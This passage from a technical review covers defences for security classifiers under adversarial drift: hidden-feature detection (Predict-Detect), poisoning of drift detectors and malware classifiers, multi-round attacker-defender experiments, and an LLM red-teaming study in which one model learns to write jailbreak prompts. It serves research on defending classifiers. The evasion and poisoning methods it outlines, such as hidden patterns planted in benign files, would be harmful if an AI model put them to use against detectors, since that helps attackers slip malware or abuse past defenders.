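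No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated the 2018 result, either by repeating the comparison of designs or by testing feature hiding over several rounds of attack and repair. Work on related defences is also at an early stage. *SAGE* (2025), which chooses a defence separately for each input, reports no earlier research on dynamic defences against deliberate evasion of machine-learning intrusion detectors. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists defences that adapt to attackers' behaviour as an open problem. It recommends testing them on a continuing stream of data against attackers who also adapt, and measuring detection, cumulative harm and long-term usefulness.

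## Experiments on detecting the drift and recovering from it

A defender who keeps features in reserve still has to notice an attack, label some of the new inputs, and retrain. In simulations, comparing the public classifier with a hidden one reveals attacks that other methods miss, and the defender needs few labels to recover. But retraining also gives attackers a new target, because they can supply some of the data the defender learns from.

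### Few labels after deployment

Many drift detectors track how often the classifier is wrong. When errors rise, the detector issues a warning, and the system starts saving recent inputs to train a replacement. If errors keep rising, the replacement takes over. This works only if someone supplies the true label of each input soon after the classifier makes its prediction. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express write in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that when true labels are not instantly available, it is extremely hard to monitor models on very large datasets while controlling false alarms.

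Labels also cost money. Suppose a mail provider accepts a million messages a day, 1% of which are spam that evaded the filter, and can pay people to label 1,000 of the million. A random sample of that size would contain about ten of these spam messages, which may be too few to retrain on. Letting the classifier label its own new inputs would avoid this expense, and researchers have tried it with jailbreak prompts, which people write to get chatbots past their safety rules. However, a classifier that mistakes an attack for legitimate data will label it as legitimate in the new training data.

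Some detectors therefore work without labels. The simplest kind compares the features of recent inputs with those of the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It does this even when the classifier is still accurate on the new inputs. A burst of holiday newsletters could set off the alarm, and the defender would then pay for labels that reveal no problem. Such detectors can also miss real changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that common detection methods miss some patterns of drift.

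Sethi and Kantardzic had earlier proposed MD3, a method that tracks the share of inputs falling in the classifier's margin, the region near the decision boundary where it is least certain. For classifiers without a natural margin, MD3 counts the inputs on which the members of an ensemble disagree. Ordinary drift often changes only a few informative features, which is enough to make the members disagree. In their earlier tests, MD3 did about as well as a detector that had every label, and it raised fewer false alarms than one that monitored all changes in the inputs.

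An attacker can defeat MD3 by staying out of the margin. The careful attacker from the experiments on classifier design uses only inputs on which its own classifiers agree. The defender's ensemble confidently accepts these inputs, so the share of inputs in the margin barely changes while accuracy falls sharply. Sethi and Kantardzic simulated one such attack on each of four datasets, and MD3 raised no alarms. Its accuracy was within half a point of the accuracy of a classifier that was never updated.

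Detectors based on statistical changes have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) studies modifications to Windows malware meant to evade the classifier while keeping the usual measures of drift low.

### How Predict-Detect works

Predict-Detect, the system that Sethi and Kantardzic built around hidden features, uses a labelled training set to rank features by how well each one separates legitimate from malicious examples. Going down the ranking, the defender assigns features alternately to two models, because a random split could leave most of the useful features in one model. If the data come from separate sources, such as a face scan and a fingerprint, the defender can give one source to each model instead.

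The prediction model answers every query. The detection model classifies the same inputs, but its answers never leave the system. When training each model, the defender replaces the other model's features with a fixed value, so both models can take complete inputs while using only their own features.

Attackers can't learn anything about the hidden detection model by probing, so attacks that evade the prediction model only partly evade the detection model. The two models then disagree more often than before, which the defender can see without any labels.

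To know how much disagreement is normal, the defender trains both models on nine tenths of the training data and compares their answers on the remaining tenth. Repeating this for each tenth gives an average rate of disagreement, PD_ref, and its standard deviation, σ. After deployment, the system updates a running rate with each input t:

PD_t = λ × PD_{t−1} + (1 − λ) × d_t

Here d_t is 1 if the models disagree about the input and 0 if they agree. The constant λ equals (N − 1)/N, so for N = 500 the newest input has a weight of 1/500 and older inputs gradually fade. The system raises an alarm when

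|PD_t − PD_ref| > θσ

where θ sets the sensitivity. Sethi and Kantardzic used θ = 3 for streams in which half the inputs were malicious.

The defender obtains labels only after an alarm, for the next N inputs. If the prediction model's accuracy on them is more than θ standard deviations below its normal level, the defender treats the attack as confirmed, trains both models on the new labels, and recalculates the normal rates. Otherwise, the alarm was false, and the defender has used N labels but keeps the existing models.

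As an illustration, suppose the models normally disagree on 5% of inputs and σ is 1 percentage point, so the alarm goes off above 8%. If an attack raises disagreement to 30%, the running rate passes 8% after 64 inputs. Most of the delay before a repair therefore comes from collecting and labelling the next 500 inputs.

### Five attacks in a row

Sethi and Kantardzic tested Predict-Detect on simulated streams made from four of the datasets used in the experiments on classifier design. Each stream had 100,000 inputs, divided into five rounds of 20,000. The attacker mixed probes into its ordinary malicious traffic during the first half of each round, then used the results of those probes to develop an attack for the second half. It repeated this in each round against the defender's current model. After each alarm, the defender obtained labels for 1,000 inputs.

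The table gives accuracy over the whole stream, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | No updating | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same split | Predict-Detect, new split | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| CAPTCHA | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Phishing | 50.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

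On the phishing stream, a classifier that never changed was right about half the time, because half of the inputs were malicious and the attacks got nearly all of them past it. MD3 detected two of the five attacks. Predict-Detect detected all five, and when it split the features again after each attack, its accuracy was within about a percentage point of that of the detector that had every label.

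It did this with labels for 5% of the stream, but the share depends on how often attacks occur. Each alarm requires 1,000 labels, so five alarms require 5,000 in a stream of 100,000 samples. One attack over the same period would have required 1%, and each false alarm adds another 1%. With the original split, Predict-Detect raised one false alarm on the phishing stream and two on the digits, so it needed labels for 6% and 7% of them.

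The timing of the simulated attacks favours the defender. After a repair, the attacker keeps sending traffic that no longer works and then uses thousands of inputs for probing, so nearly 19,000 inputs (R) pass before the next attack. If a repair takes about 1,000 inputs (F), the protected share of the stream, R/(R + F), is 95%. If attackers returned after 2,000 inputs, that share would fall to about two thirds, and the defender would have to label the remaining third.

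The simulation also supplies labels as soon as the system has collected the inputs. A provider that accepts a million messages a day receives 1,000 in about a minute and a half, far less time than people need to label them. On the phishing stream, each additional 1,000 inputs of delay per attack would lower overall accuracy by a little over two points. A provider whose staff needed a day to label the sample would lose most of the benefit of a fast alarm unless it had a temporary way to limit the damage.

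Detection may work with fewer than half of the features hidden. In streams with one attack, Sethi and Kantardzic gave the detection model only 25% or 10% of the features, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. But at 10%, the system raised two alarms instead of one on the phishing data and three on the digits. They recommend hiding between 25% and 50%. Hiding fewer features leaves more information for everyday classification but less that is unknown to attackers.

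### When attacks are rare

Most operators see far fewer malicious inputs than legitimate ones, which makes attacks harder to notice. In the worked example, suppose only 5% of inputs are malicious and the two models disagree on half of those. Disagreement then rises from 5% to only 7.25%, below the 8% needed for an alarm.

Sethi and Kantardzic lowered θ to 1.5 for their tests of rare attacks. In the example, this would put the threshold at 6.5%, and the system would detect the attack after about 550 inputs. But the running rate varies by about 0.7 points through chance alone, so a threshold only 1.5 points above normal would cause frequent false alarms, each of which would use up labels.

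Rare attacks are also hard to learn from. Suppose the defender collects 500 inputs after an alarm, 25 of which are malicious, and can label only 25 of the 500. A random sample of that size would contain 1.25 malicious inputs on average, and more than a quarter of such samples would contain none.

Predict-Detect can make a better choice of inputs to label, because attack inputs tend to be among those on which its two models disagree. Sethi and Kantardzic spent up to half of the labelling budget on these inputs. They spent the rest on inputs on which the models agreed, to check whether legitimate data had changed. They compared this method with random sampling on the artificial data, with one attack in 20,000 inputs.

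The experiments used the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked inputs that are malicious with the share of malicious inputs that the classifier blocks, and is high only if both are high. Accuracy would be misleading, because a classifier that let everything through would be right 95% of the time.

| Malicious share | Inputs labelled after an alarm | F-measure, random sampling | F-measure, sampling from disagreements |
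|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 of 500 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 25 of 500 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 25 of 500 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 50 of 500 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5% | all 500 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

When 5% of inputs were malicious and 25 inputs were labelled, choosing from the disagreements made 48% of the labelled set malicious, compared with 4% under random sampling. When half of the stream was malicious, a random sample already contained enough attacks, so the choice of method hardly mattered.

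The last row shows roughly how precise these figures are. The two methods are the same when all 500 inputs are labelled, but their scores differ by 0.05. The difference of 0.18 with 25 labels is much larger, so it probably reflects a real advantage.

The artificial data suit this method unusually well. If the budget for disagreements was 12 inputs, nearly all 12 must have been malicious, so the models seldom disagreed about legitimate inputs. Real legitimate mail is more varied and would use up some of those labels. Sethi and Kantardzic also found an advantage for the method on the three other datasets, in a milder test with 10% malicious inputs and 50 labels.

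### Whether to reshuffle the features

After an attack, the defender can retrain both models on their existing features, or rank all the features again and divide them between the models again. In the tests with five attacks, a new split raised accuracy by 1.7 points on average. An attack changes which features are informative, so the old split can leave one model with too few informative features.

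But a new split moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where attackers can probe them. If each feature had an even chance of being public in each round, on average only one or two of the 46 phishing features would stay hidden through all five rounds. An attacker who kept the results from every round could combine them into a nearly complete picture of legitimate data, which is what data nullification requires.

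The simulated attacker never did this but started afresh in every round, so the experiment measured the benefit of reshuffling without its main risk. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of no documented attack that collected information in this way, but they still advise defenders to retrain on the existing split first and reshuffle the features only if that split no longer gives acceptable accuracy. If the same attackers keep coming back, preserving the reserve matters more than a difference of 1.7 points. Reshuffling is the better choice if each attack comes from a different group that shares nothing with the others.

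### Conditions behind the results

Each half of the features must be good enough to classify inputs without the other. Sethi and Kantardzic checked this on five security datasets. On four, including two collections of spam, a model using the weaker half was within one point of the accuracy of a model using every feature. On the phishing data, it was 4.2 points worse. The two spam collections had about 500 features each, which could be divided into as many as ten sets without accuracy falling by more than ten points.

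This test shows that both halves are informative, but they must also be hard to imitate together. If one model uses the number of links in a message and the other uses the number of web addresses, an attacker who changes the first will also change the second. Both models will then classify the attack as legitimate. Assigning features by rank does not prevent this. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest grouping correlated features before the split, but they did not test it. An attacker who starts from a copy of a genuine message would also get past both models, for the same reasons that limit feature hiding in general.

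The simulation drew legitimate inputs from the same fixed collection throughout. Real legitimate data change, so false alarms would be more common in practice, and 5% is probably a low estimate of the labels needed at that rate of attack.

Real data would give a better test, but researchers seldom know when drift occurred in it. To address this, *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) adds artificial changes at known times to seven real data streams. These include changes in how common each class is, swapped labels, and rearranged or filtered features. None of these changes depends on the deployed classifier, so a detector could do well on all of them and still miss attackers who have learned to evade the classifier.

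### False drift and poisoned retraining

Predict-Detect assumes that attackers want to go unnoticed. Some may prefer to trigger alarms, since each alarm uses up labels and may lead the defender to retrain on bad data. Supplying data to corrupt what a classifier learns is called poisoning. Sethi and Kantardzic leave attacks on retraining and labelling to later research.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe three harms from poisoned data that resembles drift. Such data can make a system adapt when nothing has changed, slow its adaptation to a real change, and draw the labelling budget towards worthless examples. The attacker may insert scattered bad examples or a coherent group that looks like a new kind of data. A coherent group is more dangerous because methods that remove isolated outliers will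 not catch it.

The defence is a detector that learns what current data look like. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each example and then reconstructs it. If the network reconstructs recent batches less and less accurately, the data have probably changed. The detector follows the trend in the reconstruction error and signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next.

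A detector that keeps learning can learn from poisoned data, so Korycki and Krawczyk added two safeguards. One limits how much extreme examples can change the network's weights. The other models what corrupted data look like and switches off the inputs that appear corrupted.

The experiments compared the detector with five standard ones on six artificial and six real data streams of about one million to ten million examples each. One experiment gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples, and the other inserted between 10 and 100 false groups of 250 examples each. All the detectors worked with the same type of classifier.

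Korycki and Krawczyk define their measure as the share of accuracy that a system loses under attack, but they treat higher values as better. The results make sense only if the measure is the share of accuracy that the system keeps. The averages over the 12 streams, interpreted this way, are as follows.

| Attack | Examples with labels | Best standard detector | Detector with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
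| Wrong labels | all | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Wrong labels | 5% to 30% | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False groups | all | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| False groups | 5% to 30% | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The false groups did more harm even though they made up at most 2.5% of a stream. With enough of them, systems using the standard detectors did worse than random guessing. Most of the new detector's advantage came from its safeguards, and without them it was only slightly better than the standard ones. On a stream of network intrusion data with false groups, its score was 0.26 without safeguards, 0.53 with the limit on extreme examples, 0.62 with the model of corrupted data, and 0.72 with both.

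These attacks did not adapt to the new detector. The experimenters chose the wrong labels at random and produced the false groups with standard data generators, whereas a real attacker could search for examples that pass both safeguards. Attackers also can't supply wrong labels if the provider's own staff label every training example, though they might do so through a "not spam" button.

The defence also relies on poison being a small and intermittent part of the data, while real drift grows over time. An attacker could make poison look like real drift by increasing it slowly. A new spam campaign also begins as a small and unusual group of messages, so a detector that treats such groups as poison may delay needed repairs to the filter. Korycki and Krawczyk tested whether their detector ignored false drift while following ordinary changes, but not whether it detected a new evasion campaign.

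### Attacks on malware drift detectors

Malware analysts often use drift detectors to decide which files to examine by hand. A detector may still flag a malware file as unusual when the classifier mistakes it for harmless software, so an attacker has to evade both. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tests how well attackers can do this.

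Researchers in Toronto trained classifiers and drift detectors on one collection of Windows programs and another of Android apps. Each detector ranked the files from a later month by how unusual they looked. In most tests an analyst examined the top 500, which was 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware harmless and the detector ranked it too low to reach the analyst.

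The attackers knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models. They looked for a single change they could apply to any malware. They could add to a file but not remove anything from it, which on Windows restricted them to 17 of the 2,381 features.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone, with the success rate on Windows rising from 78% for the smallest changes to 100% for large ones. When a detector called CADE also checked the files, enlarging an already large change could lower the rate of success against both. CADE compresses each file to a short list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the centre of each class, relative to the typical distance in the training data. Large changes produced values unlike anything in training, so the altered malware landed far from the centre of the harmless class.

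A second detector, Transcendent, ranked the same kind of malware differently because it measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. It treats files well inside the harmless region as typical, even if they are far from the region's centre. Large changes designed to fool the classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

The attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal representation of Windows files than when it used a separately trained one. This fits the reasoning behind Predict-Detect, since a detector adds little protection if the changes that fool the classifier also fool the detector.

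Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning against a defender who retrained on unusual files from sharing platforms where anyone can upload. The attackers uploaded harmless programs with a hidden pattern, and the defender correctly labelled them harmless. Retraining could then teach the classifier to associate the pattern with harmless software and accept malware that contains it.

The classifier was very vulnerable to this attack. In one Windows test, 100 poisoned files gave it a 100% success rate, although the original training set contained more than 22,000 programs. When the attack also had to evade the drift detector CADE, adding more poisoned files sometimes made it less successful. CADE has to keep enough detail about each file to reconstruct it, so a large number of similar poisoned files could not all fit close to the centre of the harmless class. Retraining then moved files with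 the hidden pattern further away, where they looked more unusual. In one Windows test with a small version of CADE, their average distance from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger version, which had more room for detail, the distance fell slightly from 0.63 to 0.59.

A defender shouldn't rely on this crowding effect. The attackers designed each change using a substitute for either the classifier or CADE's compression model, but never both. An attack that accounted for both might avoid the large changes that made malware look unusual. The poisoning tests also assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker, whereas a real defender would add genuine files too.

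Yang and colleagues did not test a separate countermeasure. Examining more files would make evasion harder but take more of the analysts' time. A defender could also retrain only on files from trusted sources, which would block this poisoning route but might leave out the newest malware. Checking the origin of harmless files is especially important because the poisoned files in this study had correct labels, so a check for labelling errors would not have caught them.

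## Experiments in which attacker and defender adapt in turns

The tests of malware drift detectors stopped after one evasion or one poisoned retraining. This can show that a defence can fail, but operators also need to know whether repairs keep working as attackers respond and whether attackers ever run out of new methods, which only tests over several rounds can show. Predict-Detect faced five simulated attacks in a row, but the attacker used the same method each time. In the experiments below, both attacker and defender change their methods.

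The design of such an experiment can decide its result. Suppose retraining cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 10%, and a week later attackers have brought it back to 50%. The retraining looks excellent if the experiment ends there, but poor if it runs for another week. The result also depends on what each side can see, because attackers who can study the retrained classifier will find its gaps, while those who have to guess may miss them. The proofs about alternating updates showed that the side that updates less often can end up leading, yet most experiments just give each side a turn. The defender also has to choose whether to train on only the latest attacks or on all those it has seen.

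### Rehearsing attacks in advance

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, tested a defender who invents attacks and trains the classifier on them in advance. They collected websites over 40 days, including 17,091 malicious ones, and described each site by 124 features, such as the length of its address and its number of scripts. Their classifier was a decision tree, which classifies a site by comparing a series of its features with threshold values. With four harmless sites for every malicious one, it was 99.68% accurate and missed 0.79% of the malicious sites.

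Attackers who had the tree could alter a site to change the answers to the tree's questions. One attack algorithm starts with the last question in the chain and alters the feature behind it, so that the site goes down the neighbouring branch. It continues until the tree classifies the site as harmless. The other algorithm compares the site with every chain that ends in "harmless" and picks the one that needs the fewest changes. The first algorithm altered about seven features per site, and the tree then missed 87.6% of malicious sites. The second altered about six, and the tree missed 89.1%.

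To prepare for this, the defender runs an attack algorithm on its own malicious examples, trains a second tree on the altered sites, attacks that tree, and continues for eight rounds. It then flags a site if the original tree classifies it as malicious or if most of the nine trees do. The attackers have the original tree but never see the other eight. They can run similar rounds against trees they train themselves, but they release only the final version of each site, so the two sides interact only once.

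The defender's accuracy depended heavily on whether it had prepared for the algorithm the attackers used. When both sides used the same algorithm and built each round on earlier ones in the same way, accuracy was between 92% and 97%. When the defender had prepared for one algorithm and the attackers used the other, accuracy was between 74% and 88%, and the defender missed 27% to 81% of malicious sites. Four fifths of the sites were harmless, so a classifier that accepted every site would have been 80% accurate. The two algorithms tend to alter different features, so preparing for one helps the defender little against the other.

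More rounds of rehearsal helped the defender mainly until it had run as many as the attackers. In most of the combinations Xu and colleagues tried, accuracy rose markedly when the two numbers matched. With the defender's rounds fixed at eight, attackers usually gained by rehearsing more. Against the best defence, raising the attackers' rounds from one to nine increased the share of missed sites from 3.7% to 8.0%.

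Rehearsing lowered accuracy on unattacked sites by at most about half a percentage point, so Xu and colleagues conclude that a defender can always rehearse without worrying about side effects. But the share of harmless sites that the defender wrongly flagged rose from 0.14% to as much as 0.93%, which would mean over six times as many false alarms. Under attack, the reported rate was 2% to 14%. This is odd, because the attackers changed only malicious sites, so the defender should have classified the harmless ones as before. The large differences between matched and mismatched algorithms are therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures.

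### Forgetting old attacks

A defender who retrains only on the latest attack may lose protection against earlier ones. For example, spammers might first break up words with dots and later move their text into images. A filter retrained only on the images may no longer recognize the dotted words, so the spammers can use them again. Keeping examples of every old attack in the training set prevents this, but the set grows and the newest attack makes up a shrinking part of it.

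Xu and colleagues compared three ways for the defender to build each round of rehearsal. In the first, the defender returns to the original sites each time and attacks the original tree with new random choices. In the second, the defender takes the altered sites from the last round and uses them to attack the newest tree. In the third, the defender also attacks the newest tree, but uses a version of each site picked at random from all the earlier rounds, which draws on the whole history without enlarging the training set.

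Attackers have the same three options. The table shows the share of malicious sites the defender missed after the attackers rehearsed for nine rounds, with both sides using the algorithm that looks for the fewest changes.

| Defender builds on | Attackers build on original sites | Attackers build on last round | Attackers build on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sites | 7.2% | 22.1% | 18.7% |
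| Last round only | 46.7% | 37.7% | 42.1% |
| All earlier rounds | 8.5% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

A defender who built only on the last round missed at least four times as many malicious sites as one who used all the rounds, even though the trees from earlier rounds still voted. This is probably because changes accumulate from round to round, so the later trees learn from sites that resemble real malicious ones less and less.

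The defender that used the whole history did about equally well whatever the attackers built on, and its accuracy hardly depended on which side had rehearsed for longer. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend this method to a defender who doesn't know how attackers adapt. However, when this defender rehearsed with the wrong attack algorithm, it still missed between 27% and 70% of malicious sites.

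### Two programs that learn how to adapt

The 2014 defender followed a fixed procedure. Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Under Fire*, used reinforcement learning for both sides, so that each learned from experience which actions earned it the highest reward. The contest concerns a network monitor that classifies packets, the small units in which computers send data. The attacking program alters malicious packets in ways that leave them working, for example by changing the number of routers a packet may pass through. The defending program chooses among four ways of updating the classifier:

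- Online learning retrains on a small random sample of recent packets.
- Active learning requests labels for the packets about which the classifier is least certain.
- Continual learning combines packets that the classifier finds easy with ones it finds hard, to add new knowledge without losing the old.
- Pseudo-labelling treats the classifier's own confident predictions as true labels.

The two programs take turns over 120 batches of data. The attacker treats the current classifier as fixed and learns to evade it. The defender then receives the altered packets along with new ones and updates the classifier, which the attacker faces in its next turn. Rivas and colleagues ran the experiment on two collections of recorded traffic, CIC-IDS from 2017 and ACI-IoT from 2023, with three learning methods for the attacker (SAC, DDPG and PPO). The figures for ACI-IoT are balanced accuracy, which weights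 each class equally however common it is.

| Data and attacker | Original classifier, before attack | Original classifier, under attack | Updated classifier, before attack | Updated classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS, SAC | 97.1% | 64.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% |
| CIC-IDS, DDPG | 97.5% | 64.3% | 93.7% | 77.6% |
| CIC-IDS, PPO | 96.3% | 69.4% | 96.1% | 75.9% |
| ACI-IoT, SAC | 97.6% | 68.5% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
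| ACI-IoT, DDPG | 94.6% | 69.7% | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| ACI-IoT, PPO | 93.5% | 69.5% | 85.9% | 68.4% |

On CIC-IDS, the defender's update raised accuracy under attack by 6 to 14 points. On ACI-IoT, accuracy under attack fell slightly after the update, and accuracy before the attack fell by 8 to 15 points. The attack caused a smaller drop after the update (18 points instead of 29 in the first ACI-IoT row), but only because the classifier was already less accurate when the attack began.

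Rivas and colleagues give more prominence to a gain of about 30 percentage points in accuracy when the defender adapted to a new dataset. Two or three updates, each using 25 to 30 samples, raised accuracy from 62–65% to as much as 92%. But these tests ended with the defender's move, and the table shows how much accuracy can fall after the attacker responds.

The defender's reward shows how far ahead it looks. It receives a flat 10 points whenever accuracy is above a set threshold. Otherwise,

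reward = 50 × (gain in accuracy) − 10 × (share of the training data used)

One percentage point of accuracy is thus worth 0.5, which is also the penalty for using 5% of the training data. Over several updates below the threshold, the gains add up to the difference between the final and the initial accuracy, so the defender gets the most reward by ending its turn with an accurate classifier. The formula doesn't count accuracy after the attacker's reply. Reinforcement learning can teach a program to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but this defender learns to optimise only the current round, because it responds to attacks that already exist and no later reward depends on how those attacks change.

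The average rewards for the four actions were 0.22 for active learning, 0.15 for online learning, −1.47 for continual learning and −4.66 for pseudo-labelling. The failure of pseudo-labelling is unsurprising, since the classifier trains on its own mistakes as if they were correct. The reward may understate the value of continual learning, because remembering old attacks helps only when they return, and the reward counts that benefit only if the test data include such attacks. For organizations short of time, Rivas and colleagues recommend retraining on a few random samples.

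### A censor that retrains four times

In the next experiment, the classifier belongs to a censor, and the "attackers" are people who want to use a blocked application. The censor cannot read encrypted connections, so it guesses the application from the sizes, directions and timing of the first 30 packets. In *NETGUISE*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) built a program that makes a blocked application look like a particular allowed one, such as video streaming. The program can delay packets or pad them to make them larger, but it cannot shrink, reorder or add packets.

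In each round, the evader first trains a new version of the program against its own stand-in for the censor's classifier. The experimenters measure how often the real classifier mistakes a disguised connection for the chosen allowed application. The censor then trains a new classifier on its original data and an equal amount of correctly labelled disguised traffic from that round. The table compares NetGuise with three earlier evasion methods tested the same way on traffic from virtual private networks.

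| Method | Before retraining | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| PANTS-BB | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| BAP | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Each round of retraining helped the censor, but by less than the one before. NetGuise's success rate fell by 19.6 points, then by 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. If each further drop were a little over half the previous one, the rate would level off near 39%, but four drops are too few to forecast this with confidence.

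NetGuise's lead over the best earlier method grew from 21 to a peak of 30 points after the first retraining, then shrank to 26 points by the fourth. Wu and colleagues describe the advantage as widening over the rounds, which is true only of the ratio between the two success rates, which rose from 1.3 to 2.4. Simple methods such as BAP, which applies the same learned pattern to every connection, soon became almost useless. A censor that had tested its retraining only against BAP would have greatly overestimated how well the retraining worked.

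All these figures were measured after the evader had adapted to the new classifier. The table doesn't show how well each new classifier detected the previous round's disguises, which the censor would still face until evaders updated their software. If updates took months, the censor could benefit from retraining most of the time, even though evasion recovered by the end of every round.

The censor also discards each round's disguised traffic after using it once. Wu and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of a single round of adaptation, but the censor may then lose its ability to detect earlier disguises. The evader also starts from scratch each round, so it may rediscover a disguise that the censor can no longer detect. This could account for some of the remaining 43.5%. The 2014 results on malicious websites make that plausible, and repeating the experiment with a censor that keeps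 its old examples would show whether it does.

The contest unrealistically lets the evader read all 30 packets before it alters the first, so Wu and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit. When NetGuise had to handle packets as they arrived, its average success rate against a censor that didn't adapt was 33.2% on the same traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic. They didn't run the four rounds under these conditions, so it's unclear whether the success rate would also level off or fall to almost zero.

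### Changing what the classifier sees

The censor can watch traffic for longer or ignore features that evaders can easily alter, instead of retraining on the same information. The second column below shows the F-measure on undisguised traffic, averaged over application types.

| What the censor uses | F-measure on ordinary traffic | NetGuise's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets, all features | 97.2% | 82.4% |
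| First 50 packets, all features | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets, all features | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| First 30 packets, without sizes | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| First 30 packets, directions only | 41.5% | 2.7% |

Watching 50 packets reduced evasion about as much as four rounds of retraining, and the classifier became slightly more accurate on ordinary traffic. However, the censor has to decide later and keep more data on each connection. Using only packet directions nearly eliminated evasion, because padding and delays cannot change them, but the classifier was too inaccurate to be of much use.

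These tests had no further rounds, so the evader kept altering only the first 30 packets, although it could have started to disguise later ones too. The tests therefore don't show whether switching once to a longer window would work better over many rounds than retraining repeatedly. NetGuise succeeded 51% of the time on average over the four rounds after the first retraining. A censor that switched once to 50 packets and never retrained would do better only if evaders who adapted to the longer window succeeded less often than that. Wu and colleagues measured a 43.6% success rate before any such adaptation, so the advantage could easily disappear.

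### A defender that never updates

The defender adapts in all the experiments described so far, so they don't show how the attacker would have developed against a fixed defender. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compares the two cases for chatbots. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In this experiment, one language model writes prompts meant to make a second comply with harmful requests, and a third judges whether the prompts worked. The attacking model learns from its successes over 24 rounds.

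In one run, the defending model trained on successful attacks after every second round, and in another it never changed. A third run updated the defender as in the first but halved the attacker's learning rate, so no run tested a defender that updated more slowly.

Tava measured the variety of the attacks as a fraction of their variety before training. After 12 rounds, the fraction was 0.89 against the updating defender and 0.50 against the frozen one. After 24 rounds, it was 0.55 and 0.52. The updates seem to have delayed the loss of variety but not prevented it. They also didn't make the defender noticeably safer. Over the last four rounds, 57% to 65% of attacks succeeded against the updating defender and 51% to 67% against the frozen one. Each update used only about 12 training steps, and heavier training might have had more effect.

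The delay may be real, but its size is uncertain, because with a single run of each kind, much of the difference could be chance. The first two runs had identical settings until the defender's first update, yet their variety differed by 0.16 just before it. Tava also had three earlier runs with an updating defender, which kept 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 of their variety after 12 rounds. Averaging all four updating runs reduces their gap with the frozen run from 0.40 to 0.27.

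A defender that trains against a simulated attacker sees fewer kinds of attack as that attacker improves. This narrowing is a problem because, as the 2014 experiment showed, a defender can do badly against a kind of attack it hasn't trained on.

### How far ahead the defenders look

The four experiments differ too much for a direct comparison of their success rates, but their designs can be compared.

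| Study | Horizon | Information | Order of updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Up to nine private rounds, then one encounter | Attackers have the original tree but not the hardened ones; the defender guesses their algorithm | Both sides rehearse separately, then the attackers strike | 92% to 97% accuracy with the right guess, 74% to 88% with the wrong one |
| Rivas and colleagues | 120 batches of data | Attacker faces the latest classifier; defender receives the altered packets | Alternating | Accuracy under attack rose on one dataset and fell slightly on the other |
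| Wu and colleagues | Four retrainings | Evader trains on a stand-in; censor receives the last round's disguises with labels | Alternating, with the evader last | Evasion fell from 82.4% to 43.5%, by less each time |
| Tava | 24 attacker rounds | Attacker learns which attacks worked; defender trains on them | Defender updates after every second attacker round, or never | Updates delayed the narrowing of attacks but did not clearly reduce their success |

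None of these experiments compares a long-horizon defence with a myopic one. The three recent ones test repeated myopic updating, because every update fits only the attacks at hand. The 2014 study by Xu and colleagues comes closest, because its defender prepares for several future rounds and they varied the number of rounds. But they scored a single encounter, so a defender could not accept more damage early in return for less damage later.

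A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that makes the direct comparison for a classifier, but some research on related problems comes close. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) models a defender who protects a set of targets against repeated attacks, choosing each move based on the previous round to maximise long-term results. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), a defender repeatedly picks whichever of two strategies would have worked better against the attacks so far. An attacker who anticipates this can arrange a cycle of 13 attacks in which the defender picks the wrong strategy five times. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) simulates an attacker and a defender who take turns adjusting to each other in a control system. The attacks grow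 over the rounds, and the two sides may never settle.

A direct test would run a myopic defender and a long-horizon defender against the same adaptive attacker, and would include the time and labels needed for repairs in each defender's total loss. The test would also have to run long enough for the difference to appear, which took over a month in the example of the two mail filters.

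## Evidence from data collected over months and years

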